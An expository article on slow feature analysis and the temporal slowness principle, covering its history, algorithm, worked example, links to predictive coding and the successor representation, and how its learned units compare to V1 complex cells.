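# Temporal slowness objectives and the interpretability of what neural networks learn from them

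## The slowness principle and what counts as an interpretable representation

Temporal slowness is a principle for training neural networks without labels. The network learns to produce outputs that change as little as possible from one moment to the next while still carrying information about the input. Computational neuroscientists began using the principle around 1990, mostly to explain how a visual system could learn to recognise things from a stream of unlabelled images. A later question is whether it also makes the inside of an artificial network easier for a person to understand.

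When someone carries a camera through a room, the brightness at any one pixel changes quickly as table edges and wallpaper stripes slide across the sensor. The camera's position and the objects in view change much more slowly. Crossing the room takes several seconds, and the table stays in view for most of the way. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, simulated this situation with a virtual rat in place of the person. Each frame was a colour picture of 40 by 320 pixels, or 38,400 numbers, but only three quantities varied in the simulation: the rat's two position coordinates and the direction of its head.

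The slowness principle is the hypothesis that useful features of the world change more slowly than raw sensory signals, so a learner can find them by learning outputs that change slowly. Wiskott (2014), in the encyclopedia entry *Slow Feature Analysis*, illustrates the difference with a zebra grazing in the savanna. The scene changes slowly, but the zebra's stripes make the receptors in an observer's eye flip between high and low values whenever the zebra or the observer's gaze moves. An animal or a network receives only these receptor signals. If slowness distinguishes the signals that come from the zebra itself, a learner can look for them without a teacher.

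A few basic terms first. A neural network is a function made up of many small parts, the units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of a whole layer together form a representation of the input. Training changes the weights so as to improve a score, the objective. ("Unit" will also cover the outputs of learned functions that nobody would draw as a neuron, such as polynomials.)

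### Where the idea came from

Escalante and Wiskott (2012) write that Hinton was "probably" the first to formulate the slowness principle. *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton's 1989 survey, describes it in three sentences and reports no experiment on it. The survey first discusses networks that learn to copy their input to their output through a narrow middle layer, which forces that layer to form a compact code. Hinton then suggests making all or part of the code change slowly by using each middle unit's state for the previous input as its target. Inputs that are close in time then get similar codes. He called this sensible provided that the process generating the inputs has underlying parameters that change more slowly than the inputs do.

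Two learning rules followed in 1991. *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences* (Földiák, 1991) proposed one of them, now called the trace rule. In ordinary Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when its input and the unit it feeds are active together. The trace rule replaces the unit's present activity with a fading average of its recent activity. If a unit responded to a chair on the left of the image, its average is still raised when the chair has moved to the right, so the connections from the new position also grow stronger.

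Földiák later tested a similar rule with two colleagues at Oxford. In *Learning invariant responses to the natural transformations of objects*, Wallis, Rolls and Földiák (1993) suggested a trace that fades over about half a second. Two views that close together are likely to show the same object, since one object seldom follows another with any consistency. They swept three simple shapes, including a "T", across the artificial retina of a four-layer network, 1,000 times in all. They then scored each unit by how strongly its response depended on which shape was present relative to where the shape was. The best units in networks trained with the trace scored much higher than the best units in networks trained without it or left untrained. The test was small, with three shapes and one kind of movement, and they call for larger ones.

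Mitchison (1991), in *Removing Time Variation with the Anti-Hebbian Differential Synapse*, reversed the sign of the differential Hebbian rule, so that a connection weakens when its input and the unit's output change together. Inputs that make the output fluctuate therefore lose influence. The rule can shrink the weights to zero, because a unit with no working inputs never changes. Every slowness objective has to prevent this trivial solution, called collapse, in which a representation is perfectly slow because it is constant. Mitchison prevented it by conserving the total weight. Many different sets of weights still gave the same minimal variation, so he had to add a further term to choose among them. The same problem recurs whenever someone wants to interpret units individually, because slowness alone does not determine which slow solution a unit learns.

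The models of brain cells that made the principle well known mostly use a later method, slow feature analysis (SFA), which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in *Slow Feature Analysis* (2002). SFA finds the instantaneous functions of an input whose outputs vary most slowly, under the constraints that each output has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the others.

### Slow output from a single moment

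The word "instantaneous" in that definition is important because it rules out low-pass filtering. Averaging each camera pixel over the last ten seconds would produce a slow signal, but the result would be a late and mostly useless grey blur, from which it would be hard to tell where the carrier is now. Slowness methods require the learned function to compute its output from the input at a single moment, with no memory of earlier inputs to average.

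So the objective demands slow outputs from a computation that has no access to the past. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, describe this as an apparent paradox and argue that it is the source of the method's value. A function of a single frame can vary slowly over a film only if something in the frames themselves varies slowly and the function picks it out. If the input has no slow cause behind it, there is nothing to find. (Their own experiments fed in two successive frames at a time, which is not strictly instantaneous but still leaves no room for smoothing.)

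Time therefore matters only during training. Franzius and colleagues stress that the trained model can produce its output from a single snapshot. Shuffling the film's frames after training would not change the model's output for any frame, but it would change the output of a smoothing filter.

This makes the output invariant, meaning that it stays the same when some aspect of the input changes. The textbook biological example is the complex cell of the primary visual cortex, which responds to an edge of a given orientation anywhere within a small region. Földiák suggested that his principle might help explain how such cells develop.

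What the network learns to ignore depends on how things move in the training data. Wiskott and Sejnowski, describing the project that produced SFA, expected a network trained on moving patterns to become invariant to position and one trained on patterns of changing size to become invariant to size. In the room, heading varies quickly and position slowly if the carrier walks slowly but keeps looking around, and the reverse is true if the carrier walks quickly with a steady gaze. Franzius and colleagues got responses to place or to head direction from the same network by changing the relative speed of turning and walking.

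### Four senses of "interpretable"

People who call a representation interpretable may be referring to quite different findings. The word "represents" is similarly ambiguous in neuroscience. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) try to resolve this ambiguity by distinguishing the relations that claims about representation conflate. Their distinctions apply to artificial units with little change.

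In its most demanding everyday sense, "interpretable" means that one unit follows one variable that a person can name. Suppose a unit in the camera network is meant to track distance from the north wall. Write r for its activation, s for that distance and n for something else, such as the direction the camera faces. Pohl and colleagues define three quantities, each running from 0 to 1:

- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
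- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. I is mutual information, how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given the variable that follows". High sensitivity means an observer can use the activation to work out the distance. High specificity means little besides distance makes the activation vary. Invariance to heading means that, at any given distance, turning the camera doesn't change the unit's activation.

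A unit can do well on one of these and badly on another. A unit that switches on in the northern half of the room is highly specific but not very sensitive, because its output doesn't determine the exact distance. A unit that outputs noise scores 1 for invariance, because heading has no effect on it, and 0 for sensitivity. Invariance is useful only if the unit also carries information, which is also why slowness objectives need a safeguard against collapse.

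The condition "at any given distance" matters too. If the carrier tends to face the window whenever the north wall is near, a unit that encodes distance well will correlate with heading. The unit is still invariant to heading as long as this correlation disappears once distance is fixed.

In a weaker sense, a representation is interpretable if a linear probe can read the variable from the whole layer, whether or not any single unit encodes it. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train, after the network is finished, to predict a labelled property from the activations; a linear probe uses only a weighted sum. The probe must be simple if it is to measure how accessible the variable has become. No layer can hold more information about position than the pixels it receives, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover position from the pixels directly. Pohl and colleagues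 make the same point about the brain, where sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas.

In a third sense, from statistics, a representation is interpretable if its learned outputs are the world's true underlying variables, here two coordinates and a heading. Identifiability is the guarantee that an objective recovers these variables, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. In a paper on time series with a hidden driving force, Wiskott (2003) found that SFA could estimate a single force accurately, up to a constant offset and a factor. Recovering several variables at once is harder. In *Slow Feature Analysis*, a theoretical study from the same year, Wiskott (2003) proved that when two outputs are equally slow, rotating the pair into two new mixtures gives an equally good solution.

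The last sense is causal. If a unit means "north wall close", then artificially raising its activation should make the system behave as though that wall were close. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality and insist that correlations cannot establish it, since a signal may carry information that nothing downstream uses. Their example of strong evidence is a 1990 experiment in which stimulating monkeys' neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion shifted the monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction.

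The layer of slow outputs in the virtual rat's network passes the probe test, but its individual units fail the naming test. Each output forms a pattern spread over the whole floor, so no single output stands for one place. A final linear step turns these outputs into units that, like hippocampal place cells, are each active in only one part of the environment. Since a weighted sum was enough to produce "the rat is in this corner", a linear probe with the same weights could have read that from the slow outputs before the final step.

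The place-like units pass the naming test, at least roughly, but they are not the room's coordinates. Finding the distance to the north wall, for example, requires combining the activity of many units. Whether this counts as identifying the coordinates depends on which transformations we consider harmless.

A unit may also be mislabelled because two features always occur together in the data. Suppose the only bookshelf stands against the north wall, and the carrier always faces the bookshelf when close to that wall. A unit for "bookshelf in view" and a unit for "north wall close" then behave identically on every recorded frame, and a probe trained for either will succeed. Moving the bookshelf is the only way to tell them apart. Pohl and colleagues describe a parallel case in which a brain response that tracks the colour of apples seems to track their ripeness, because the experimenters used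 a variety in which only the red ones are ripe.

A robot's network might also encode its exact position in two easily interpreted units but steer by something else, such as the amount of floor visible in the lower half of the frame. Changing the position units would then not affect its steering. Conversely, shifting the network's activity along a direction spread over hundreds of units might reliably turn the robot, even though no one can say what any of those units means.

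### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting readable networks from slowness objectives runs as follows.

1. The causes that matter in an input change more slowly than the input itself.
2. A network trained for slow outputs recovers those causes.
3. It recovers them in units that a person can read.
4. All of this still holds in large networks.

The first premise is about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on neural networks. Escalante and Wiskott state it for animals, saying that the position and identity of prey and of fellow animals change much more slowly than the sensory signals that encode them. Hinton had stated it as a conditional. The premise describes what is usual, so fast changes that matter, such as a cup falling off a table, don't refute it. Neither do slow changes that may matter to no one, such as daylight fading over an afternoon. But both kinds of exception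 affect how widely the premise applies.

The second premise concerns the objective and the functions available to it, and the sense of "interpretable" that fits it best is identification. This premise could be false even if the first is true. The network might be too simple to compute position from a single frame, or the slowest output might encode daylight, with position encoded in a faster one.

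The choice among the four senses becomes important with the third premise. Read strictly, the premise is that single units track nameable variables. A good result from a linear probe supports only a weaker version, that the variables are present somewhere in the layer in an accessible form. Showing that changing a unit has the effect its name predicts requires a separate experiment that intervenes on the unit.

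The fourth premise extends the other three from small networks that learned three shapes, or one simulated room, to much larger networks. Large networks also often train on other objectives, sometimes with labels, and many of them process text. In text, the closest equivalent to a moment is a position in a sequence of words, and the input doesn't change smoothly from one position to the next as it does when a camera moves through a scene.

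## Slow feature analysis: the objective, the algorithm and its relatives

Whether slow outputs recover the causes behind an input depends partly on what exactly the learner minimises. Slow feature analysis gives the most precise answer. It starts from an input signal x(t), a list of N numbers at each moment, and a family F of candidate functions. From F it picks functions g₁, g₂ and so on, whose outputs yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) have the smallest possible Δ-values:

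Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and the angle brackets for an average over the training data. The outputs must also meet these conditions:

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every i < j (decorrelation)

The unit variance constraint prevents the objective from being minimized by shrinking the outputs toward zero. Without it, halving an output would quarter its Δ-value. Berkes and Wiskott describe the zero-mean constraint as a convenience that keeps the other conditions simple, but it also excludes a constant output of 1, which satisfies ⟨y²⟩ = 1.

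Decorrelation stops the second output from repeating the first. It also orders the outputs by slowness, so y₁ is the slowest signal available, y₂ is the slowest that is uncorrelated with y₁, and so on. Uncorrelated outputs can still share information. For example, sin t and cos 2t are uncorrelated, yet sin t determines cos 2t. Berkes and Wiskott therefore slightly overstate the effect when they write that decorrelation makes different outputs code for different aspects of the input.

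Δ-values are hard to picture, so *Learning Invariance Manifolds* (Wiskott, 1998), an early statement of the method, converts each one into the number of oscillations that a pure sine wave with the same Δ-value would make over the training period. For a period of length 2π, that number is the square root of Δ.

### The eigenvalue problem

Suppose first that F contains only weighted sums of the inputs, y = wᵀx, and that the inputs have zero mean. Dividing the Δ-value by the variance builds the unit-variance condition into the objective, which becomes

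Δ(y) = (wᵀAw) / (wᵀBw), with A = ⟨ẋẋᵀ⟩ and B = ⟨xxᵀ⟩.

B is the covariance matrix of the input and records how its components vary together. A records the same thing for their rates of change. Linear algebra has a standard result for ratios of this kind: the weight vectors that minimise them solve

Aw = λBw,

the generalised eigenvalue problem. A solution w is a vector that A and B both send in the same direction, and λ is the ratio of the two resulting lengths. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ equals the Δ-value of the output, so sorting the solutions by eigenvalue sorts the outputs by slowness. Decorrelation comes for free, since solutions with different eigenvalues satisfy wᵢᵀBwⱼ = 0.

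Weighted sums of pixels are too weak to find much, so SFA first expands the input. With two inputs and polynomials of degree 2, it replaces the pair (x₁, x₂) by the five numbers x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Every quadratic function of the original pair is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of these five, and the problem is linear again. The whole algorithm is then short:

1. Expand each input into M basis functions and subtract the average of each over time, which gives the signal z(t).
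2. Approximate the derivative of z by the difference between successive time steps.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of z and the corresponding matrix for its derivative.
4. Solve the generalised eigenvalue problem and keep the solutions with the smallest eigenvalues.

*Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, splits the last step in two. The first part "whitens" the expanded signal, rotating and stretching the cloud of data points until it has unit variance in every direction. Any set of perpendicular directions then satisfies all the conditions. The second part finds the directions in which the derivative varies least, by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the derivative and taking the components with the smallest variance.

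The result is a global optimum within F. Methods that improve weights step by step, as in the gradient-trained networks that came later, can settle in a local optimum. The ratio above has no local minima that aren't also global, because its stationary points are the eigenvectors and only those with the smallest eigenvalue are minima. But the guarantee applies only to one family of functions and one set of training data. If F lacks the function that would extract the slow cause, SFA returns the best function F does contain. The guarantee also requires F to have finitely many basis functions, because an unlimited family calls for the calculus of variations.

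### A slow sine wave behind two fast signals

Wiskott and Sejnowski's 2002 paper contains a small example that one can work through by hand. *demo/sfaDemo.R*, a demonstration script, reproduces it with these inputs, for t from 0 to 2π:

x₁ = sin t + cos²(11t)

x₂ = cos(11t)

Both signals look fast. In x₁, sin t contributes 1/2 to the variance and the squared cosine contributes 1/8, for a total of 5/8. The mean square of its derivative is 61, so Δ(x₁) = 61 ÷ (5/8) = 97.6. For x₂, the variance is 1/2 and the mean square of the derivative is 60.5, so Δ(x₂) = 121. In Wiskott's more intuitive measure, x₁ is about as fast as a sine wave with 9.9 oscillations, and x₂ has exactly 11.

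No weighted sum of the two inputs varies more slowly than x₁ alone. Over the full period the inputs are uncorrelated, and so are their derivatives. The Δ-value of any mixture ax₁ + bx₂ is therefore a weighted average of 97.6 (for x₁) and 121 (for x₂). Linear SFA would return x₁ unchanged.

Quadratic SFA has the five expanded signals to work with, and two of them are enough. Since x₂² = cos²(11t), subtracting it from x₁ cancels the fast part exactly:

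x₁ − x₂² = sin t

After scaling to unit variance, this output has a Δ-value of 1. No function could do better on this input, because any signal computed from x₁ and x₂ at a single moment repeats after 2π, and 1 is the lowest Δ-value such a signal can have under the constraints.

The expansion has five dimensions, so there are four more outputs. Each of the five turns out to contain its own separate set of frequencies, which makes them easy to calculate:

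| Output (before centring and scaling) | Δ-value |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂² | 1 |
| x₂ | 121 |
| x₁x₂ − ¾x₂ | about 229 |
| x₁² − x₁ | about 358 |
| x₂² | 484 |

The second-slowest output is one of the raw inputs. SFA always returns as many outputs as the user requests, up to M, whether or not the data contain that many slow causes. Here the jump in Δ-value from 1 to 121 shows that there is only one, but with real images the Δ-values usually rise gradually and the user has to decide where to stop.

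If we plot x₁ against x₂, the data point moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola itself rises and falls once. The learned function has the same value everywhere on a given parabola, so it depends only on the parabola's height. Wiskott calls such a set of inputs an invariance manifold. Its points share one feature and differ only in incidental conditions. In the camera example, one manifold would contain all the pictures the camera could take while turning in a single spot.

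### Cost, and why people stack the algorithm

With N inputs, the quadratic expansion has M = N + N(N+1)/2 terms, which is 5 for two inputs and 5,150 for a hundred. Each of the two matrices has M² entries, so memory grows roughly as N⁴. The 38,400 numbers in one of the virtual rat's frames would expand to about 737 million terms, and each matrix would need more than 10¹⁷ entries. Even for pairs of 16 by 16 pixel patches, 512 numbers in all, Berkes and Wiskott used PCA to cut the input to 100 dimensions before expanding it, keeping 93% of its variance.

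Raising the degree of the polynomials makes this worse, but some slow signals need a high degree. Wiskott constructed an example in 1998 from a slow random signal s and a fast one f. The learner received f and sin(2f) + 0.5s. One pass of quadratic SFA gave an output that correlated only 0.48 with s. Wiskott then fed the three slowest outputs into a second quadratic stage, and that stage's three slowest into a third. The best correlation rose to 0.76 and then 0.94, because each added stage doubled the degree, to 4 and then 8.

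That run used a short signal and had no test data. With eight times as much training data, the correlation averaged 0.85 on the training signal and 0.74 on new signals, but varied considerably between runs. Sometimes s appeared as the second or third output instead of the first. The function that is optimal on the training data partly fits accidents in that data, and this risk grows with the size of the function family.

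For images, the usual solution is a spatial hierarchy. Wiskott's first hierarchy had a one-dimensional retina, and each group of units in its lowest layer received input from nine neighbouring sensors. The group expanded these nine inputs to 54 terms and passed on only the nine slowest combinations of those terms. Higher groups combined the outputs of neighbouring groups in the same way, until one group at the top covered 65 sensors. Five successive quadratic stages can compute polynomials of degree 32. A direct search over all polynomials of that degree in 65 inputs would involve more than 10²⁵ terms.

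Wiskott trained this network on five random patterns sliding past at constant speed. The signal at a single sensor varied as fast as a sine wave with about 51 oscillations, while the slowest output at the top varied as fast as one with just under 5. The top units rose and fell smoothly as a pattern crossed the retina. Together they responded differently to the five patterns (only weakly to one of them), although the objective has no term for telling patterns apart. Two other outputs tracked a pattern's position and hardly distinguished between patterns. Wiskott allowed that this split into "what" and "where" might be an accident of the example.

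Wiskott and Sejnowski later trained a network of this type to be invariant to position, size, rotation or contrast, and to a lesser degree illumination, by changing only the training stimuli. Performance fell when they trained it for several of these invariances at once.

Stacking loses the guarantee of a global optimum. Each group finds the best functions of its own inputs, but it discards signals that are not yet slow, some of which later stages may need. In the sine example, a first stage that could only form weighted sums and passed on only its slowest output would keep x₁ and drop x₂, so no later stage could recover sin t exactly.

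### Slow and predictable

A slow signal is easy to predict, since its next value is close to its present one. So is slowness just a cheap way of asking for predictability? Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008), in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, worked out when the two coincide. They looked for an output that keeps as little information as possible about the current input and as much as possible about the next one. Written as a quantity to minimise, this is

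I(Xₜ; Yₜ) − β I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁),

where I is mutual information and β sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If the signals are Gaussian, the mapping is linear and the statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, the solutions are the same directions that linear SFA finds.

The link is easiest to see in a single output. Let ρ be the correlation between its successive values. In discrete time, its Δ-value is

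Δ = 2 − 2ρ,

while the share of the next value's variance that the present value leaves unexplained is

1 − ρ² = Δ − Δ²/4.

A perfectly slow signal has ρ = 1 and is perfectly predictable. White noise has ρ = 0 and a Δ-value of 2, and its present value doesn't help predict the next one. A signal that flips its sign at every step has ρ = −1 and the highest possible Δ-value, 4, but is also perfectly predictable. SFA would rank it last, while a method based on prediction would rank it equal to the slowest signal. Creutzig and Sprekeler expect the two rankings to differ only for data in discrete time and to agree for continuous signals.

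SFA scales every output to unit variance, whereas the predictive method gives larger amplitudes to more predictable components and leaves out the least predictable ones until β is high enough. This weighting may better suit a nervous system with limited bandwidth.

The assumption about time is restrictive. It excludes a film of a steadily turning wheel, for example, because the film looks different when it runs backwards. The equivalence is also limited to one time step. The repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0 has ρ = 0, so one value doesn't help predict the next linearly, but two successive values determine it. Creutzig and Sprekeler concede that SFA does not maximise predictive information when earlier values also help prediction, as they do here.

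Other methods therefore optimise predictability directly. Weghenkel, Fischer and Wiskott (2016), in *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis*, call a feature predictable if its next value has low variance given the previous ones. Their algorithm was competitive with SFA and two other methods on several datasets. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) introduces a method that maximises the mutual information between past and future, using a Gaussian approximation. This method extracted the dynamics of synthetic data better than SFA did.

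The difference between slowness and predictability may be smaller on real recordings. *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis* (Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2020) reports that several algorithms that favour predictability extract features similar to SFA's from real-world data, citing an empirical comparison by Weghenkel and Wiskott (2018). Slowness is therefore a reasonable stand-in for predictability in many natural signals, though not for fast regular motion.

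Turner and Sahani gave SFA a probabilistic interpretation in 2007. Their model assumes hidden variables that change independently, with each new value equal to a fraction of the old one plus new Gaussian noise. The observed input is a linear mixture of these variables plus measurement noise. As the measurement noise shrinks to zero, fitting the model by maximum likelihood gives the same outputs as linear SFA. The model thus makes explicit a set of assumptions under which SFA is the right method, and they are fairly specific. When measurements are noisy, the best estimate of a hidden variable also uses earlier observations, so the full model smooths over time instead of computing each output from the input at a single moment, as SFA does.

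### Slowness as a walk on a graph

A Laplacian eigenmap is a method for arranging data points so that similar points get similar coordinates. It treats the points as nodes of a graph, gives each pair a connection strength Wᵢⱼ, and chooses one number yᵢ per point so as to minimise

Σ Wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

under constraints on scale like those in SFA. If we connect each frame of a film to the next one and to nothing else, this sum is the Δ-value up to a constant factor. Sprekeler made the relation precise in 2011. Time plays the part of the similarity measure, so two frames that look nothing alike count as neighbours if one follows the other.

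An ordinary Laplacian eigenmap assigns coordinates to the points it is given and offers no direct way to place a new one. SFA learns a function g in F that computes the coordinates, so it can also place new frames. Because g must belong to F, SFA may match the eigenmap only approximately.

The same graph connects slowness to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The successor representation describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The successor representation is then

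M = 1 + γP + γ²P² + … = (1 − γP)⁻¹,

where the plain 1 stands for the identity matrix. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, studied what SFA does with the same random walk. They gave it an input with one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for all the others. A weighted sum of such an input can be any function of the state.

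The equivalence takes only a few lines when the walk is reversible, meaning that its statistics are the same in both directions of time. SFA's eigenvalue problem then reduces to

2(1 − P)g = Δg, or equally Pg = (1 − Δ/2)g.

So the slow features are eigenvectors of P, and the slowest ones have the largest eigenvalues. M is a sum of powers of P, so it has the same eigenvectors. If P has eigenvalue λ, M has eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ), which increases with λ, so the eigenvectors are also in the same order. The only difference is that SFA excludes the constant vector.

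Suppose a walker in a two-room house changes rooms with a probability of 1% at each step. The slowest feature is +1 in one room and −1 in the other. It changes by 2 whenever the walker changes rooms, so its Δ-value is 2² × 0.01 = 0.04. As an eigenvector of the transition matrix P, it has eigenvalue 0.98, which agrees with 1 − Δ/2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its eigenvalue in the successor representation is about 8.5. Changing γ changes this last eigenvalue but not the feature.

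In larger environments these shared eigenvectors form grid-like patterns across the floor. Seabrook and Wiskott also found place-like patterns in the columns of the matrices that SFA uses. They distinguish these patterns from the place-like units that earlier models obtained from SFA outputs.

On a one-way street, the successor representation differs between the two ends because it encodes which states lie ahead. SFA can't distinguish the direction of travel, because the Δ-value squares every change and is therefore the same when the sequence is reversed. The formal result also assumes that the state is given, whereas SFA on camera images has to infer it from pixels using the functions in F.

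Slow features could still be useful to such an agent. In a 2013 paper on reinforcement learning, Böhmer, Grünewälder and colleagues used them as building blocks for estimating future reward. They proved that SFA minimises a bound on the estimation error, averaged over all tasks in the same environment. They also found SFA so sensitive to sampling that it sometimes failed to encode the whole set of states. For example, if an agent rarely enters a room, the features it learns will represent that room poorly.

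### Slow and straight

In 2019, Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli proposed straightness, rather than slowness, as a property of good representations. They argued that the visual system makes the curved path of a natural video through pixel space straighter, so that the brain can predict what comes next by extending the line. They estimated from people's ability to tell frames apart that natural videos follow straighter paths in perception than in pixel intensities.

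The quantity here is an angle. Let vₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁ be the step that the whole representation takes between two frames. Slowness penalises the length of vₜ. Straightening penalises the angle θ between vₜ and vₜ₊₁. If all steps have the same length |v|, then

|vₜ₊₁ − vₜ|² = 2|v|²(1 − cos θ),

so slowness concerns first differences and straightness concerns second differences with the speed taken out.

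A representation can easily be slow or straight without being both. A point moving in a straight line at constant speed has zero curvature however fast it goes, while a point moving slowly around a small circle never follows a straight path. In the camera example, two units that output the room's coordinates trace a straight line whenever the carrier walks straight. Place-like units trace a curved path through activity space, even when every unit changes slowly, because each one switches on and off as the carrier passes. Getting place-like units therefore requires a different network from getting straight paths.

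### Learning the same features online

The algorithm above needs all its data at once and solves a matrix problem, and neither is plausible for a brain. Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness*, studied whether the slowness principle could be implemented by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse changes according to the exact timing of the spikes on either side of it. Windolf and colleagues later derived a learning rule for a network of simpler units directly from the SFA objective. The rule processes one input at a time and changes each connection using only quantities available at its two ends.

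Windolf and colleagues base their derivation on the fact that, with the variance fixed, making successive outputs differ as little as possible is the same as making their sum vary as much as possible. The rule therefore strengthens connections according to sums of present and previous activity, while connections among the output units keep those outputs from duplicating one another. The updates are similar but not identical to the ones Földiák proposed in 1991, which had no theory behind them. The network still needs the expanded signal as its input. For quadratic SFA, some earlier stage of the brain would have to multiply pairs of signals, and Windolf and colleagues cite several proposed mechanisms for this without choosing one.

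## Units like those of the primary visual cortex

The standard model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, so it is one of the quadratic functions that SFA searches. Berkes and Wiskott ran that search on moving pictures to test whether the slowest functions would be units of this kind.

### Simple cells, complex cells and the energy model

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel sorted its neurons into two main groups. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge of a particular orientation at a particular position, while a complex cell keeps responding when the bar or edge shifts slightly.

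A linear filter, a weighted sum of the pixels, is a good model of a simple cell. The weights form a Gabor wavelet, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. A bright bar on a light stripe raises the output, and moving the bar sideways onto the neighbouring dark stripe turns the output negative.

Adelson and Bergen's energy model of 1985 builds a complex cell from two such filters. They have the same position, orientation and stripe width, but the stripes of one sit a quarter of a cycle to the side of the other's. The model squares both outputs and adds them. If the image is a grating of matching orientation and stripe width, with contrast A and phase φ (the position of its stripes), the two filters give roughly A cos φ and A sin φ, so the model's output is

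(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

Sliding the grating sideways changes only φ, so the output stays the same. The output measures how much contrast the patch contains at that orientation and stripe width, wherever the stripes lie.

Suppose the grating drifts steadily, so that φ = ωt. A single filter then has a Δ-value of ω². Squaring its output raises the Δ-value to 4ω², because cos²(ωt) oscillates twice as fast. Only adding the second square removes the oscillation, leaving the change in A as new content enters the patch, which is usually slower. This is a good reason to expect a search for slow quadratic functions to pair filters in this way.

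### A film made from photographs

Berkes and Wiskott made their training sequences from 36 black-and-white photographs of trees, flowers, animals, water and other natural subjects, leaving out highly geometrical man-made objects. They placed a square window on a photograph at a random position, angle and magnification, and rescaled its contents to 16 by 16 pixels for each frame. Between frames, they shifted, turned and zoomed the window by random amounts, with standard deviations of 3.56 pixels in each direction for the shift, 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees) for the turn and 0.03 for the change in magnification. Each sequence had 100 frames, and each simulation used 250,000 frames in total.

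Each input was a pair of successive frames, so a unit could respond to motion. Quadratic SFA produced 5,150 units from the input, which had been reduced to 100 dimensions, and Berkes and Wiskott studied the 100 slowest. Around the hundredth unit, the outputs varied more than 90% as fast as the pixels, and the units' preferred patterns began to lose their structure. On 400,000 new frames, the units stayed slow and largely kept their order of slowness.

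Berkes and Wiskott obtained the units within weeks, but working out what they did was harder, because each unit is a polynomial in 100 variables and can't be understood just by reading it. They therefore examined each unit as a physiologist would examine a neuron. They calculated which inputs of a fixed overall strength produced the unit's highest and lowest outputs, and measured its response to drifting gratings.

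Of the 100 units, 98 responded best to a Gabor-like pattern, and their responses hardly changed with its phase. Physiologists measure phase sensitivity with a modulation ratio. They show a drifting grating, measure the amplitude of the response's oscillation at the rate the stripes pass, and divide it by the mean response. Cells with a ratio below 1 count as complex. The highest ratio among the SFA units was 0.16.

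The other two units were the slowest, one computing the average brightness of the window and the other its square. V1 contains "tonic" cells that respond to brightness without an edge, so Berkes and Wiskott counted these units as part of the match. They conceded that someone might find such simple features uninteresting and hold them against the slowness principle, but they compared the features to the first terms of a Taylor series, which are both simple and fundamental.

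Many real complex cells do things that the energy model can't. Its output is a sum of squares, so no image can push it below its response to a blank screen. A general polynomial can also subtract squares, and most of the SFA units used this freedom to respond negatively to some patterns. This inhibition gave several of them properties that physiologists had found in V1:

| Property | Units out of 100 | In recorded V1 cells |
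|---|---|---|
| Responds to edges of any orientation | 4 | Present |
| Second, smaller peak for edges at right angles to the preferred ones | 9 | Present, share unknown |
| Response drops by over 20% when a grating becomes too long (end-inhibition) | 10 | Present |
| Response drops by over 20% when a grating becomes too wide (side-inhibition) | 7 | Present |
| Both kinds of drop together | 2 | More common than in the model |

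Berkes and Wiskott also compared the distributions of their units' properties with published recordings. The units' orientation tuning was slightly broader than that of real complex cells, but not significantly so. Their tuning for stripe width was clearly different. Most units responded to a range 0.3 to 1.4 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency), while the recorded cells' ranges were spread fairly evenly from narrow to broad. The share of direction-selective units was about the same as in the recordings, though somewhat too many units responded equally to both directions. In other simulations, the share of direction-selective units depended on how fast the window moved, and it fell to zero when most shifts were very small.

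The slowest units were usually less selective for orientation and stripe width and preferred patterns that hardly moved, whereas direction selectivity and end-inhibition were more common among the faster units. Berkes and Wiskott suggested looking for the same relation in real neurons by measuring how quickly their responses vary during natural scenes.

These units roughly pass the naming test. The description "contrast at this orientation and stripe width, anywhere in the window" predicts most of what a typical unit does. The units are only modestly readable, though, because the name refers to a property of a small image patch and not to an object or a place.

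### What the controls changed

In the first control, Berkes and Wiskott varied the movement. They ran seven simulations, one for every combination of shifting, turning and zooming, and used single frames as input to save time. Gabor-like patterns appeared only when the window shifted, and shifting alone was enough. Turning, with or without zooming, produced circular patterns. Zooming alone produced small black or white spots in the middle of the window. Neither the circles nor the spots occur in V1.

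When the movements were only shifts, the preferred patterns seemed to fill the whole window. Adding zoom, and especially rotation, made them more compact. Rotation also broadened the orientation tuning, which makes sense because a unit's output can stay steady while the picture turns only if the unit tolerates a range of orientations.

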